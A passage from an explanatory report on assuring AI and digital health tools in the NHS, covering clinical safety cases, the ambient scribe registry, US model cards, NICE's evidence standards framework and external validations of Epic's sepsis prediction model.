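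The survey covered digital technology in general, so the 70% figure is not specific to AI. It includes old systems that trusts installed before anyone asked for these documents. A council representing NHS safety officers has argued that software which has run for years without trouble is probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with the case of QRISK2, a heart-risk calculator. An error in one supplier's version affected more than 260,000 people, and nobody found the fault or acted on it for seven years. This is a good reason not to assume that software is safe because no one has reported a problem, although a safety case might have missed the error too.

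A document is also weak evidence that someone did the work well. The researchers did not assess the quality of the safety cases, and they warn that some organisations barely alter a template or adopt another organisation's safety case whole. The counts are uncertain too. Some trusts reported three technologies and others more than a thousand, which suggests they defined "technology" differently. Two of the four authors sell clinical safety services and would gain from stricter enforcement. But the organisations supplied the figures themselves, and those that could not find their records are unlikely to be doing better than the rest.

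One organisation in the survey said it did not request DCB0129 documents when it bought software, because "suppliers should provide this by default". About three-quarters of the technologies surveyed had no record of the manufacturer's safety case, which a buyer could have asked for before signing.

The same researchers looked for the causes in a follow-up study in *BMJ Innovations*, which BMJ Group summarised in August 2026. They went back to the comments in organisations' replies and added unpublished staffing figures from 163 organisations. Trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent safety officers, and integrated care boards had 0.4. The average trust in the original survey reported 107 technologies, or about 80 for each full-time equivalent officer. The situation is probably worse than that figure suggests, because most safety officers do the work alongside another job. In 11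 organisations the role belonged to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who had little time for it.

The researchers identify four causes that reinforce each other: staff misunderstand the standards, oversight is immature, the processes for checking products work poorly, and managers treat the safety officer's role as an extra duty instead of a profession. They want the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England, to enforce the standards. The staffing figures are more reliable than this explanation, which relies on short written comments. Those comments can't show which cause matters most, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't ask people what they meant, as they would have in interviews. Neither study covered general practice or adult social care, so compliance among councils that buy tools for their social workers is unknown.

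### The registry of ambient scribes

Ambient scribes spread through the NHS before many of their users had heard of these standards. In 2025 NHS England sent a warning letter about the scribes. Grimes and Oskrochi write in *The NHS's digital blind spot* that the letter revealed that many clinicians did not know they had legal obligations. NHS England opened its registry of self-certified suppliers on 16 January 2026. The registry listed 19 suppliers at launch and 30 by October.

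NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry*, the official notice, sets out the entry requirements. A supplier needs:

- a current DTAC assessment, with the certificates that go with it
- "class 1 Medical Device Accreditation"
- evidence of benefit in the NHS care setting where it proposes to sell
- experience of supplying scribes in health care, and the ability to connect to NHS systems and to meet demand
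- a video of the product performing the functions claimed for it
- a price list and an account of how it monitors performance.

The second item is called "accreditation", although manufacturers of class I devices usually declare their own compliance. The requirement is also somewhat at odds with the regulator's guidance of 29 July 2026, under which some scribes are not medical devices. NHS England updated the notice on the same day and kept the requirement. Bird & Bird interprets it to mean that suppliers need device registration "where applicable", but that most will need it in order to be listed.

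The notice accepts "case studies or reports" as evidence of benefit. It sets no minimum number of patients or clinicians and does not require a comparator or an independent author. A supplier could submit its own account of one GP practice where six doctors liked the product and thought they were finishing work earlier.

NHS England also issued the third version of its scribe guidance on 29 July. According to Bird & Bird's summary of the two documents, a scribe that offers to suggest diagnoses is a medical device even if its label restricts it to administration, because a disclaimer cannot cancel a medical function. Bird & Bird also says that calling a purchase a pilot does not remove the duties under the DCB standards, and that suppliers should be ready to show how well their products cope with regional accents, speech impairments and people who speak English as a second language. A hospital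 in Glasgow or Bradford might reasonably want this evidence before it considers the price, although the guidance binds only the Bradford hospital, which is in the English NHS.

The argument for a registry is that it saves effort, even though each local buyer must still do its own assurance. Without one, every interested trust would have to collect the same papers from the same suppliers, and a small GP practice might never manage it. NHS England now collects the papers once and shares them with buyers on request, so a trust can draw up a shortlist in days instead of weeks.

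NHS England checks only that the papers are complete, which limits the saving. If 20 trusts consider the same scribe, 20 safety officers still need to read the same manufacturer's safety case, and judging by the staffing figures, some probably won't. A proposal in the follow-up study would combine central assessment with local risk management. One expert team could judge the manufacturer's safety case once, and each trust would write only the part about its own wards. This would remove more duplication than the registry does, but NHS England would have to take responsibility for a judgement that it currently leaves to others.

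The main danger is that buyers will treat a place on the list as approval. NHS England states that it does not endorse the suppliers, but it announced the registry under a headline that began "NHS backs AI notetaking". The announcement also quoted a study in which clinicians using one scribe at nine London sites spent 23.5% more of their time interacting directly with patients, but at least 18 of the 19 suppliers on the list did not make that scribe. The law firm Bird & Bird describes the registry as "an accepted list of suppliers" in the same article that explains NHS England does not endorse them. Managers in a hurry could make the same mistake, and NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* reminds them that national planning rules direct them to deploy scribes "at pace".

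*Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)*, a page that the NHS-linked body Health Innovation West Midlands updated in November 2026, describes the effect of scribes on cost and safety as "still not well understood". The registry is useful as a shared store of documents. Its weakest part is the heading "evidence of benefit", which could lead buyers to assume that someone has assessed the evidence. NHS England could reduce that risk cheaply by stating beside each name what kind of study the supplier sent, how many clinicians took part and who paid for it.

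### Model cards in the United States

The nearest American counterpart is a disclosure rule for electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs a certification programme for this software, and hospitals rely on certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, with certified software have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, in what is often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what the cards cover, including who paid for the tool, which data it learned from, its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

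A model card contains more about accuracy than a DTAC form does. The developer still writes it, and could complete one truthfully for an alert that had never helped a patient. The rule does not cover tools that a hospital buys separately from its certified records software.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final version of a rule known as HTI-5, was published on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, it ends the model card requirement and a duty on developers to manage the risks of these tools. ONC had first proposed to cut 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It ultimately cut 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but kept its plan to remove the cards.

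ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards were meant for hospitals' procurement, governance and safety teams. This seems right, and if so, how often clinicians open the cards is a poor measure of their value.

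Leaving the matter to the FDA creates a gap because the agency doesn't review many of the tools built into health records. It still expects exempt software to make disclosures to clinicians, but it won't see them unless it has some reason to look. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the discrimination rules are now the only federal minimum for such tools. From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to require them in the contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises asking for them again with every update to the model.

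## How NICE's evidence standards framework grades digital products

Neither the DTAC form nor a safety case covers a product's benefits. An NHS buyer can assess evidence of benefit using NICE's evidence standards framework (ESF), under which products that could do more harm need more evidence. The DTAC form and the safety cases count mainly towards the first of the framework's 21 standards.

### Origin and revisions

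NHS England commissioned the framework in 2018, when many digital products were reaching the market with little evidence that they worked. According to Unsworth and colleagues, it asked for a framework that people with no expertise in medicine, IT or health technology assessment could use. The standards had to take account of how much evidence such products currently had, and to set out what a product "must" meet before the NHS commissioned it. The team shortlisted eight existing frameworks, none of which set standards of that kind, and then wrote its own with the help of 13 workshops. Most participants wanted a traditional ranking of evidence, with randomised trials as best practice for the riskiest tools and less rigorous studies as the minimum.

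NICE published a draft of the framework in December 2018 and the first full version in March 2019. It was the first health technology assessment body in the world to publish such a framework, according to *International practices in health technology assessment and public financing of digital health*, a review that makes recommendations for Hungary. The early versions left out AI that keeps learning while in use. In August 2022 NICE extended the framework to those products, added standards on data quality and environmental impact, and regrouped the higher-risk tools. Buyers do not have to follow the current text, NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018), which includes these changes.

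NICE planned to review the framework every year and expected the next update to follow the MHRA's reform of the rules for medical software. Its FAQs gave 2023 as the likely date of the first review, but in May 2026 the version history on its website still ended at August 2022. The MHRA's reform is also behind schedule. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) set out recommendations in September, and the government has since accepted all 44, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. A separate framework for adult social care is on the way, according to VODG's *Developing Evidence for Digital Technologies in Adult Social Care* (2026).

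### The three tiers

Tier A, which NICE calls "system service", is for products that save money or staff time and are unlikely to have a measurable effect on individual patients' health. Tier B products help people look after themselves or communicate about their care. They include messaging services, general health information and symptom diaries that stay with the user. Tier C products treat or diagnose a condition, or guide decisions about care. They include most regulated medical devices. A mood diary moves from tier B to tier C if it automatically sends its entries to a care team.

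In 2022 NICE divided tier C into four groups, which it adapted from an international forum of device regulators. Standard 14, the only one that applies solely to tier C, requires the supplier to provide evidence of effectiveness. The kind of study NICE accepts depends on the group.

| Tier C group | What the product does | Example | Evidence accepted under standard 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gives information for later decisions, with no immediate or near-term action | An app that sends past blood pressure readings to a clinic | A real-world evaluation of clinical utility, or an accuracy study if the product is diagnostic |
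| Drive | Helps with treatment or diagnosis, sorts patients by urgency, finds early signs of disease or guides the next step | Software that predicts who will develop a condition | At least one high-quality study in a setting relevant to the UK, which may measure accuracy, agreement with current tests or outcomes |
| Diagnose | Leads to immediate or near-term action to detect or diagnose a condition | Software that reads brain scans after a stroke | At least one high-quality study of the product, which may measure accuracy or agreement with current practice |
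| Treat | Provides therapy | A self-help programme for insomnia | At least one high-quality study that tests the treatment against current NHS care, preferably a randomised trial where that design is suitable |

### The 21 standards

NICE arranges the standards in five groups that roughly follow a product's life, from design to use.

| Group | Standards | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
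| Design factors | 1 to 9 | Proof of compliance with safety rules, details of the training data, steps taken against bias, the level of professional oversight |
| Describing value | 10 to 13 | The intended purpose, how the service works now, how it would work with the product, and the expected difference in health and cost |
| Demonstrating performance | 14 to 16 | Evidence of effectiveness, results from real use, a monitoring plan |
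| Delivering value | 17 and 18 | A budget analysis and, for more expensive purchases, a cost-effectiveness analysis |
| Deployment considerations | 19 to 21 | Data and IT requirements, plans for training staff, proof that the system can handle the number of users |

Standards 7 to 9 apply only to tiers B and C. A tier A product must meet 17 standards, a tier B product up to 20 and a tier C product up to 21.

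Some of the less prominent standards are useful for AI. Under standard 5, the supplier says which data it used to train and test the product, how it established the right answers, and how closely the people in the data resemble the intended patients. Much of this also appeared on the American model cards. Under standard 19, the supplier states how well the product works when data is missing or poor. A hospital could use that standard to ask whether a ward alert works with observations taken every six hours.

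### Standard 14 and what accuracy can prove

An accuracy study may be enough for three of the four groups in tier C. But NICE warns that accuracy alone does not demonstrate clinical utility. For diagnostic tools, it suggests linking the accuracy result to existing studies of what happens to patients after a diagnosis. Those studies may concern a different technology.

Suppose a sepsis alert identifies 20 patients a year three hours before staff would have recognised them. If an earlier study found that treating patients three hours sooner saved one life for every 25 patients, the supplier can estimate that its alert would save 0.8 lives a year. The estimate assumes that staff act as soon as the alert appears and that the 20 patients resemble those in the earlier study. Neither is certain on a ward where most alerts are false alarms. Linking evidence in this way works better for a test that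 settles a diagnosis, because the doctor who ordered the test is waiting for the result.

Older versions of the framework were stricter about alerts. Unsworth and colleagues describe the April 2021 version, which listed early warning software as an example in its "calculate" group. The minimum evidence for that group was a high-quality study comparing the tool with existing care, although the outcome could be diagnostic accuracy. Best practice was a randomised trial showing better clinical outcomes in a setting relevant to the UK. Buyers had a set of questions for deciding when to insist on best practice, including how badly someone could be hurt if the product failed.

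The 2022 revision, which opened the framework to self-learning AI, removed the two levels and with them the framework's clearest call for randomised trials of hospital alerts. NICE now accepts an accuracy study for such software. It says a buyer should tolerate less uncertainty when a missed diagnosis could kill or disable someone, but it doesn't name a study design that would reduce that uncertainty.

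### Pilots, monitoring and money

Standard 15 applies to every tier and requires real-world evidence that the product can deliver its claimed benefits. The supplier has to show that a UK health or care service has piloted the product successfully, and may do so with a statement from the pilot site. The statement would confirm that the product did its job, fitted into the service and caused no unintended harm, that users accepted it and used it as expected, and that outcomes improved.

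NICE sets no minimum size or length for the pilot and doesn't require a comparison group. A letter from one enthusiastic manager could meet the standard, much like the case studies that NHS England accepts for its registry of scribes. NICE says larger or longer studies may help when a product is expensive or would force a service to reorganise. For AI, it suggests running the product in silent mode on local data before staff see its output.

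Standard 16 asks the supplier and the buyer to agree on a plan for tracking use of the product after purchase and, for AI, any changes in its performance. The plan may cover how often the supplier will retrain the model, where the new data will come from, how they will detect worse performance for a particular group of patients, and who will be told about it. NICE does not specify how large a decline would justify switching the product off, so a buyer who wants such a threshold has to negotiate it with the supplier.

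Standard 17 requires a budget impact analysis, which estimates how a purchase would change the buyer's spending, usually over five years. Suppose a trust spends £2m a year on agency nurses, and a supplier expects its rostering software to cut that by 10%. The software costs £100,000 a year and training adds £20,000 in the first year, so the trust would save £80,000 that year. NICE asks suppliers to test assumptions such as the 10% cut. If agency spending fell by 6%, the trust would only break even in the first year, and if it fell by 4%, the trust would lose £40,000. The 10% could come from a study, but NICE also accepts estimates from health and care professionals.

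The analysis should also separate cash savings, such as lower agency bills, from gains in capacity. If an AI scribe saves a doctor 40 minutes a day, the hospital gains capacity but its salary bill stays the same.

Standard 18 adds a cost-effectiveness analysis when the cost is "substantial" for the buyer. The preferred form is cost–utility analysis, which measures benefits in QALYs. If the benefits can't be measured that way, the supplier can list the costs and effects side by side. Because "substantial" depends on the buyer's budget, the same product might need this analysis for a small council but not for a large hospital trust. This is sensible for a single purchase but works less well when 100 trusts buy the same product separately, since each could reasonably judge its own cost too small to analyse.

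### The reduced set for new products

NICE has an early deployment set of 16 standards for products that are safe enough to use but too new to have much evidence. NHS programmes can use these standards to choose products for a pilot that will generate the missing evidence. The products must already have any regulatory approval they need.

The set leaves out standards 14, 15, 17, 18 and 21, which cover evidence of effectiveness, real-world evidence, the two economic analyses and the load test. The supplier still describes the benefits it expects, and for an early product a description without numbers may be enough.

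The user guide, NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2019), states that the aim is for evidence from the pilot to support full deployment afterwards. But the only performance standard left in the set is the monitoring plan, which covers how much people use the product and whether its performance changes. A pilot could follow such a plan for two years without ever comparing the product with ordinary care. The set also has no deadline. A buyer who adopts it should write down at the start what comparison the pilot will make and when the pilot will end.

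### Three products, classified

The buyer first checks that the product is in scope, which rules out surgical robots, training tools and software built into a device. The buyer and the supplier then agree on the intended purpose, find the matching tier and work through its standards. If a product fits more than one tier, the highest applies.

A rostering tool proposes nurses' shifts from records of leave, sickness and past demand. It is meant to save money and managers' time, so it belongs in tier A. NICE's nearest example is a system for managing "non-clinical staffing", but that isn't quite the same because too few nurses on a ward can harm patients. Tier A becomes harder to defend if the tool uses data on how ill each patient is to move nurses, because NICE puts systems that use individual health data to guide care decisions in tier C.

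An ambient scribe that drafts clinical summaries could belong in either tier A or tier C if it is on NHS England's registry of scribes. The user guide lists an app for "documenting patient encounters" under tier A, but it also puts medical devices in tier C, and a supplier needs class 1 device status to join the registry.

NICE last revised the guide in August 2022, before scribes built on large language models had spread through the NHS, and its example may be a much simpler app. A summary also resembles the products in the "inform" group, because the next doctor may rely on it when deciding on treatment. If the scribe leaves out a symptom, that doctor may never learn of it. The "inform" group is the safer choice for a buyer, and the supplier would then have to produce a proper evaluation, perhaps of how often the drafts contain errors. A scribe that also suggests diagnoses belongs in tier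 C on any reading, probably in the "drive" group.

A sepsis alert falls in NICE's "diagnose" group by elimination. Tier A excludes early warning systems that monitor vital signs. The "drive" group includes tools that find early signs of disease but excludes those that trigger immediate or near-term action, and a nurse should respond to a sepsis alert within minutes.

| Standard | Rostering tool (tier A) | Scribe (tier A, or "inform" in tier C) | Sepsis alert ("diagnose" in tier C) |
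|---|---|---|---|
| 14: effectiveness | Nothing | Nothing in tier A; in tier C, a real-world evaluation | At least one high-quality study, which may measure only accuracy |
| 15: real-world evidence | A statement from a pilot site | A statement from a pilot site | A UK pilot, possibly with a period in silent mode |
| 16: monitoring | Use of the tool and savings | Use of the tool and errors after each update | Accuracy over time and in different groups of patients |
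| 17: budget impact | A simple comparison with current costs | A simple comparison in tier A, a full analysis in tier C | A full analysis, including staff and IT costs |
| 18: cost-effectiveness | Only if the cost is substantial for the buyer | Only if the cost is substantial for the buyer | Only if the cost is substantial for the buyer |

### How the supplier's wording can lower the tier

The tier depends on the intended purpose, and the supplier writes the first description of that. Suppose a company has a program that calculates each ward patient's risk of sepsis. It could describe the program in several ways without changing a line of code:

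- "Alerts staff that a patient may have sepsis" puts it in the "diagnose" group.
- "Helps clinicians identify patients at risk" suggests the "drive" group.
- "Displays a risk score for review on the next ward round" suggests the "inform" group.
- "Forecasts demand for intensive care beds" could put it in tier A, where the company owes no evidence of effectiveness.

Moving a tool from "diagnose" to "drive" changes little under standard 14, because an accuracy study can meet the standard in either category. The move could matter more for device regulation. NICE's suggested mapping puts a tool for a critical condition in class III if it diagnoses, class IIb if it drives decisions and class IIa if it only informs them. The evidence required changes most when a tool moves to tier A.

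NICE has partly anticipated the problem by defining intended purpose to also take account of how people are likely to use the product. If staff at the pilot hospital ran to the bedside whenever the score turned red, the buyer has good reason to reject the description about ward rounds. Buyers can protect themselves by writing down, before they read the brochure, who will see the output and what those people will do next, and then classifying the product from their own description.

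Sometimes the supplier describes the product honestly but the buyer wants only part of it. When a product's functions fall into different tier C groups, NICE tells buyers to classify it by the highest group they are considering. That classification holds only while the other functions stay switched off, so it is worth including this condition in the contract.

### Who uses the framework

Nobody seems to have counted how many NHS purchases involve the framework. By December 2020, according to Unsworth and colleagues, people had viewed its web page more than 55,000 times, downloaded the framework more than 19,000 times and downloaded the budget analysis template just over 1,500 times. These figures show interest in the framework, much of it perhaps from companies and researchers. Researchers have applied the standards to products such as diabetes apps in *Application of the National Institute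 for Health and Care Excellence Evidence Standards*. The figures don't show whether any hospital has rejected a product because it failed a standard.

NICE's surveys were small. Of the 46 people who completed the first survey, 93% understood what the standards were for and 80% knew how to use them. Some doubted that the NHS had enough people able to do the economic analysis. The 52 responses to a second survey in 2019 were mostly positive, but respondents wanted NICE to do more to involve commissioners and social care, who were supposed to use the framework for buying. The trade body techUK (2022) later asked for clearer categories and for examples of how the framework would work in practice.

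On its website, NICE names two organisations that use the framework. Health Technology Wales uses it to judge whether a product is mature enough for a full appraisal. The other is the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a part of NHS England that ran the Artificial Intelligence in Health and Care Award, which was worth more than £100m.

NICE's case study *Accelerated Access Collaborative* explains how the award used the framework. The award's most advanced winners were already on the market but lacked the evidence for large-scale NHS purchase. The award paid NICE's advisory team to compare each product with the standards and list the gaps, so that the company knew what further evidence to collect. One winner analysed photographs of skin lesions for signs of cancer. Its evaluators had planned a cost–benefit analysis, which expresses every benefit in pounds, but switched to a cost–utility analysis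 because the framework called for one. This gave the result in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the units NICE uses for medicines.

In this case, the framework improved the evaluation before it began. But the award had a dedicated evaluation lead, outside evaluators and NICE specialists, whereas a trust buying one product may have only a procurement officer and a part-time safety officer.

### NICE's case for a modest standard

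NICE says it set the standards at a level that is "realistic and achievable" for companies but still high enough to give the NHS confidence. It cites the pace of software updates and the difficulty small companies have in getting research funding and clinical trial expertise. It also argues that products posing more risk to patients should need stronger evidence of effectiveness, and those posing more risk to the budget should need stronger economic evidence. "System service" products therefore do not need clinical studies.

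The case for proportionate evidence requirements is strong, since a messaging app hardly needs a clinical trial. NICE appears to be moving the same way in its own assessments. In NICE's *Consultation comments and responses*, respondents to proposed changes to its assessment manual welcomed "more flexible, proportionate evidence expectations" for health technology other than medicines.

The case for "achievable" is weaker, because the evidence suppliers can easily produce may not tell buyers what they need to know. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026), a conference abstract, reports the gaps NICE found in its own published assessments. The most common essential gap, in 15 of 27 topics, was effectiveness data that lacked a comparison with standard care or covered too short a period. If NICE had required that evidence, many products would have failed to meet the framework,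 and buyers might have stopped using it, since it is voluntary. Because NICE accepts less, a product can meet the framework even if its effect on patients is unknown.

### Objections

NHS England originally wanted standards that products must meet, but buyers may ignore the resulting framework. Meeting the standards doesn't mean that NICE or the NHS has approved a product, and it doesn't lead to payment. HTN reports that the latest DTAC revision brought the form's scope closer to NICE's, but the revision did not add questions about benefit. Buyers also can't assume that device regulation fills this gap. According to HTN, 61% of respondents to the national commission's call for evidence thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient.

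Making the framework compulsory would help only if someone checked compliance, as the many missing safety cases show. An easier step would be for large framework agreements to require suppliers to publish their answers to the 21 standards. Each trust could then read the same document and spend its time judging the evidence.

Another objection is that NICE expresses a preference for randomised trials only for products that treat patients. This is reasonable for software that reads scans, because a trial large enough to detect a reduction in deaths might need tens of thousands of patients, and linking the software's accuracy to what doctors already know about treatment may be good enough. I find this defence much less convincing for alerts, because their value depends on how busy staff respond to them. Unsworth and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the framework treats products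 as standalone tools when many are parts of a service.

The exemption for efficiency tools is harder to justify. NICE bases the tiers on risk to patients, so the supplier of a product that promises only to save time needs little evidence that it does. The supplier has to compare costs with current practice, but can base the figures on a pilot site's statement and professional opinion. A time saving is one of the easier claims to test. A hospital could give an AI scribe to a random half of the staff who volunteer, compare how long both groups spend on notes over two months, and learn more than it would from pilot sites' statements.

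Others criticise the framework as too demanding for companies and too slow to adapt. Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies*, argue that it suits static products better than AI that changes with new data. They give the example of KardiaMobile, a portable heart monitor that uses AI. They say it was difficult to evaluate with traditional trial methods, and difficult to produce economic evidence for it that NICE would accept. They also say that the demand for extensive trials shuts out small companies. They propose assessing products in stages as evidence accumulates, and testing them in a "sandbox", a controlled real-world setting where developers can improve them as they go.

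The paper is an opinion piece with no new data, and parts of it don't match the framework. A company can meet most of the standards without a trial, and NICE already accepts real-world evidence, recommends silent mode for AI and has a reduced set of standards for early products. The paper's suggestion that machine learning could adjust the evidence standards in real time would leave suppliers unsure what they had to prove. In *Aligning vision and reality*, Das-Gupta and Begley (2026), who lead an NHS innovation body in south London, are more favourable. They call the framework a "strong foundation" for matching evidence to the type of product, and would like device regulators to adopt a similar system of tiers for AI.

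Bahadori and colleagues are right that the framework handles product changes poorly. NICE calls for a new evaluation when a product's intended purpose changes, or when new functions move it to a different group. If a supplier replaces the language model in its scribe, the purpose stays the same, but the new model may make quite different mistakes. The buyer will hear about the change only if the monitoring plan requires the supplier to report it, and will then have to decide alone whether the old evidence still applies.

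## Testing accuracy claims on local patients

Under NICE's framework, an accuracy study may be enough evidence for a sepsis alert, but its results apply to the patients and records of the hospitals that took part. The same software can be much less accurate at another hospital. To find out how accurate it is there, the hospital has to test it on its own patients, which is known as local validation.

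### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

A model's accuracy may not carry over from one hospital to another because hospitals differ in their patients, working practices and data quality, according to *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review. Chemotherapy often causes abnormal blood counts, and a model trained on few cancer patients may mistake these for signs of infection. Working practices matter because the model receives only what staff record. If doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried, the fact that a patient was tested is itself a sign of possible illness, but not at a hospital that tests everybody. Positive predictive value also falls where sepsis is rarer.

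A less visible problem is the training label, the answer that developers attach to each past case for the model to learn from. Records often don't contain exactly what a hospital wants to predict, so developers choose a substitute, such as a billing code. The model can then predict the billing code accurately but be poor at predicting what the hospital wants to know.

### How the Epic sepsis model spread

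Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026). Prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it early.

In 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' electronic records software. Epic built its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The model, released in 2018, calculates a score every 15 minutes from data already in the record. This made it convenient for hospitals that used Epic's software, and hundreds of them adopted it. Epic had also paid some health systems up to $1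 million in incentives for adopting its algorithms, according to a STAT investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an independent test three years after the release. The test used stored records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The team used its own definition of sepsis, which combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes backed by clinical signs.

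| Measure, with an alert at a score of 6 or more | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC (all thresholds) | 0.63 |
| Sepsis cases flagged (sensitivity) | 843 of 2,552, or 33% |
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 of 38,455, or 18% |
| Alerts that were right (positive predictive value) | 12% |
| Flagged cases in which the patient did not get antibiotics in time | 183 |

The alert could have sped up late treatment in only those 183 cases, and the model flagged about 38 patients for every such case.

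The specificity works out at 83%, which may sound respectable. The formula for positive predictive value (PPV) shows why so few alerts were right:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, is 7%, then 70 of 1,000 admissions have sepsis and 930 do not. At 33% sensitivity, the model flags about 23 of the 70 and misses the other 47. At 83% specificity, it wrongly flags 17% of the 930, or about 158 people. Roughly one in eight of its 181 alerts is therefore correct.

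### What the model had learned

The way Epic labelled sepsis cases explains much of the gap between its figures and Michigan's. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, but hospitals need alerts mainly for the cases their doctors miss.

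The model's first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and started treatment could raise the patient's score. In a later study, described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than chance when assessed only on data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but a model that misses 67% of cases at a score of 6 would miss at least as many at a higher score. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong and said the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

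The company also cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health and a 7% fall at Yale. But an alert may prompt staff to diagnose milder cases, which lowers the death rate because those patients would have survived anyway. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of a before-and-after study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital.

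Results elsewhere varied widely. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two public emergency departments in Texas, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases with a median warning of zero minutes.

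Accuracy can also change over time at the same hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that the model's alerts jumped at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 changed the mix of patients. According to STAT, the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

The problem extended beyond sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled studies of several Epic tools, including those for deterioration, readmission and missed appointments. Overall, the tools were less accurate in independent tests than Epic had reported, and results differed greatly between hospitals.

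### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. In company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the algorithm on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

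Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
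|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. At Michigan, it detected 60% of sepsis cases, compared with 33% for the first version in the 2021 study, which defined sepsis differently. The share of alerts that were correct was about the same for both versions.

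The differences between sites matter just as much to a buyer. A hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss far more than 40% of its cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, because sepsis was much less common at MetroHealth.

Even these figures overstate the model's performance. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

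The alerts were also live during the study. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look right. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the second version in silent mode, with its scores hidden from staff. They trained it on about 250,000 past encounters at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern United States, and tested it on 198,494 new ones in 2024. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in training, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions.

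The AUC was lower, at 0.75, for the sickest patients, those admitted to hospital from the emergency department. This is not apparent from the overall figure because about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and few of those patients had sepsis.

The second version did not lose accuracy when the team, using the training definition, counted only scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. In the same kind of check, the first version's AUC had fallen from 0.62 to 0.47. But the second version's AUC fell to 0.75 when the team counted only scores from before the first lactate test, which can also signal that a doctor is worried.

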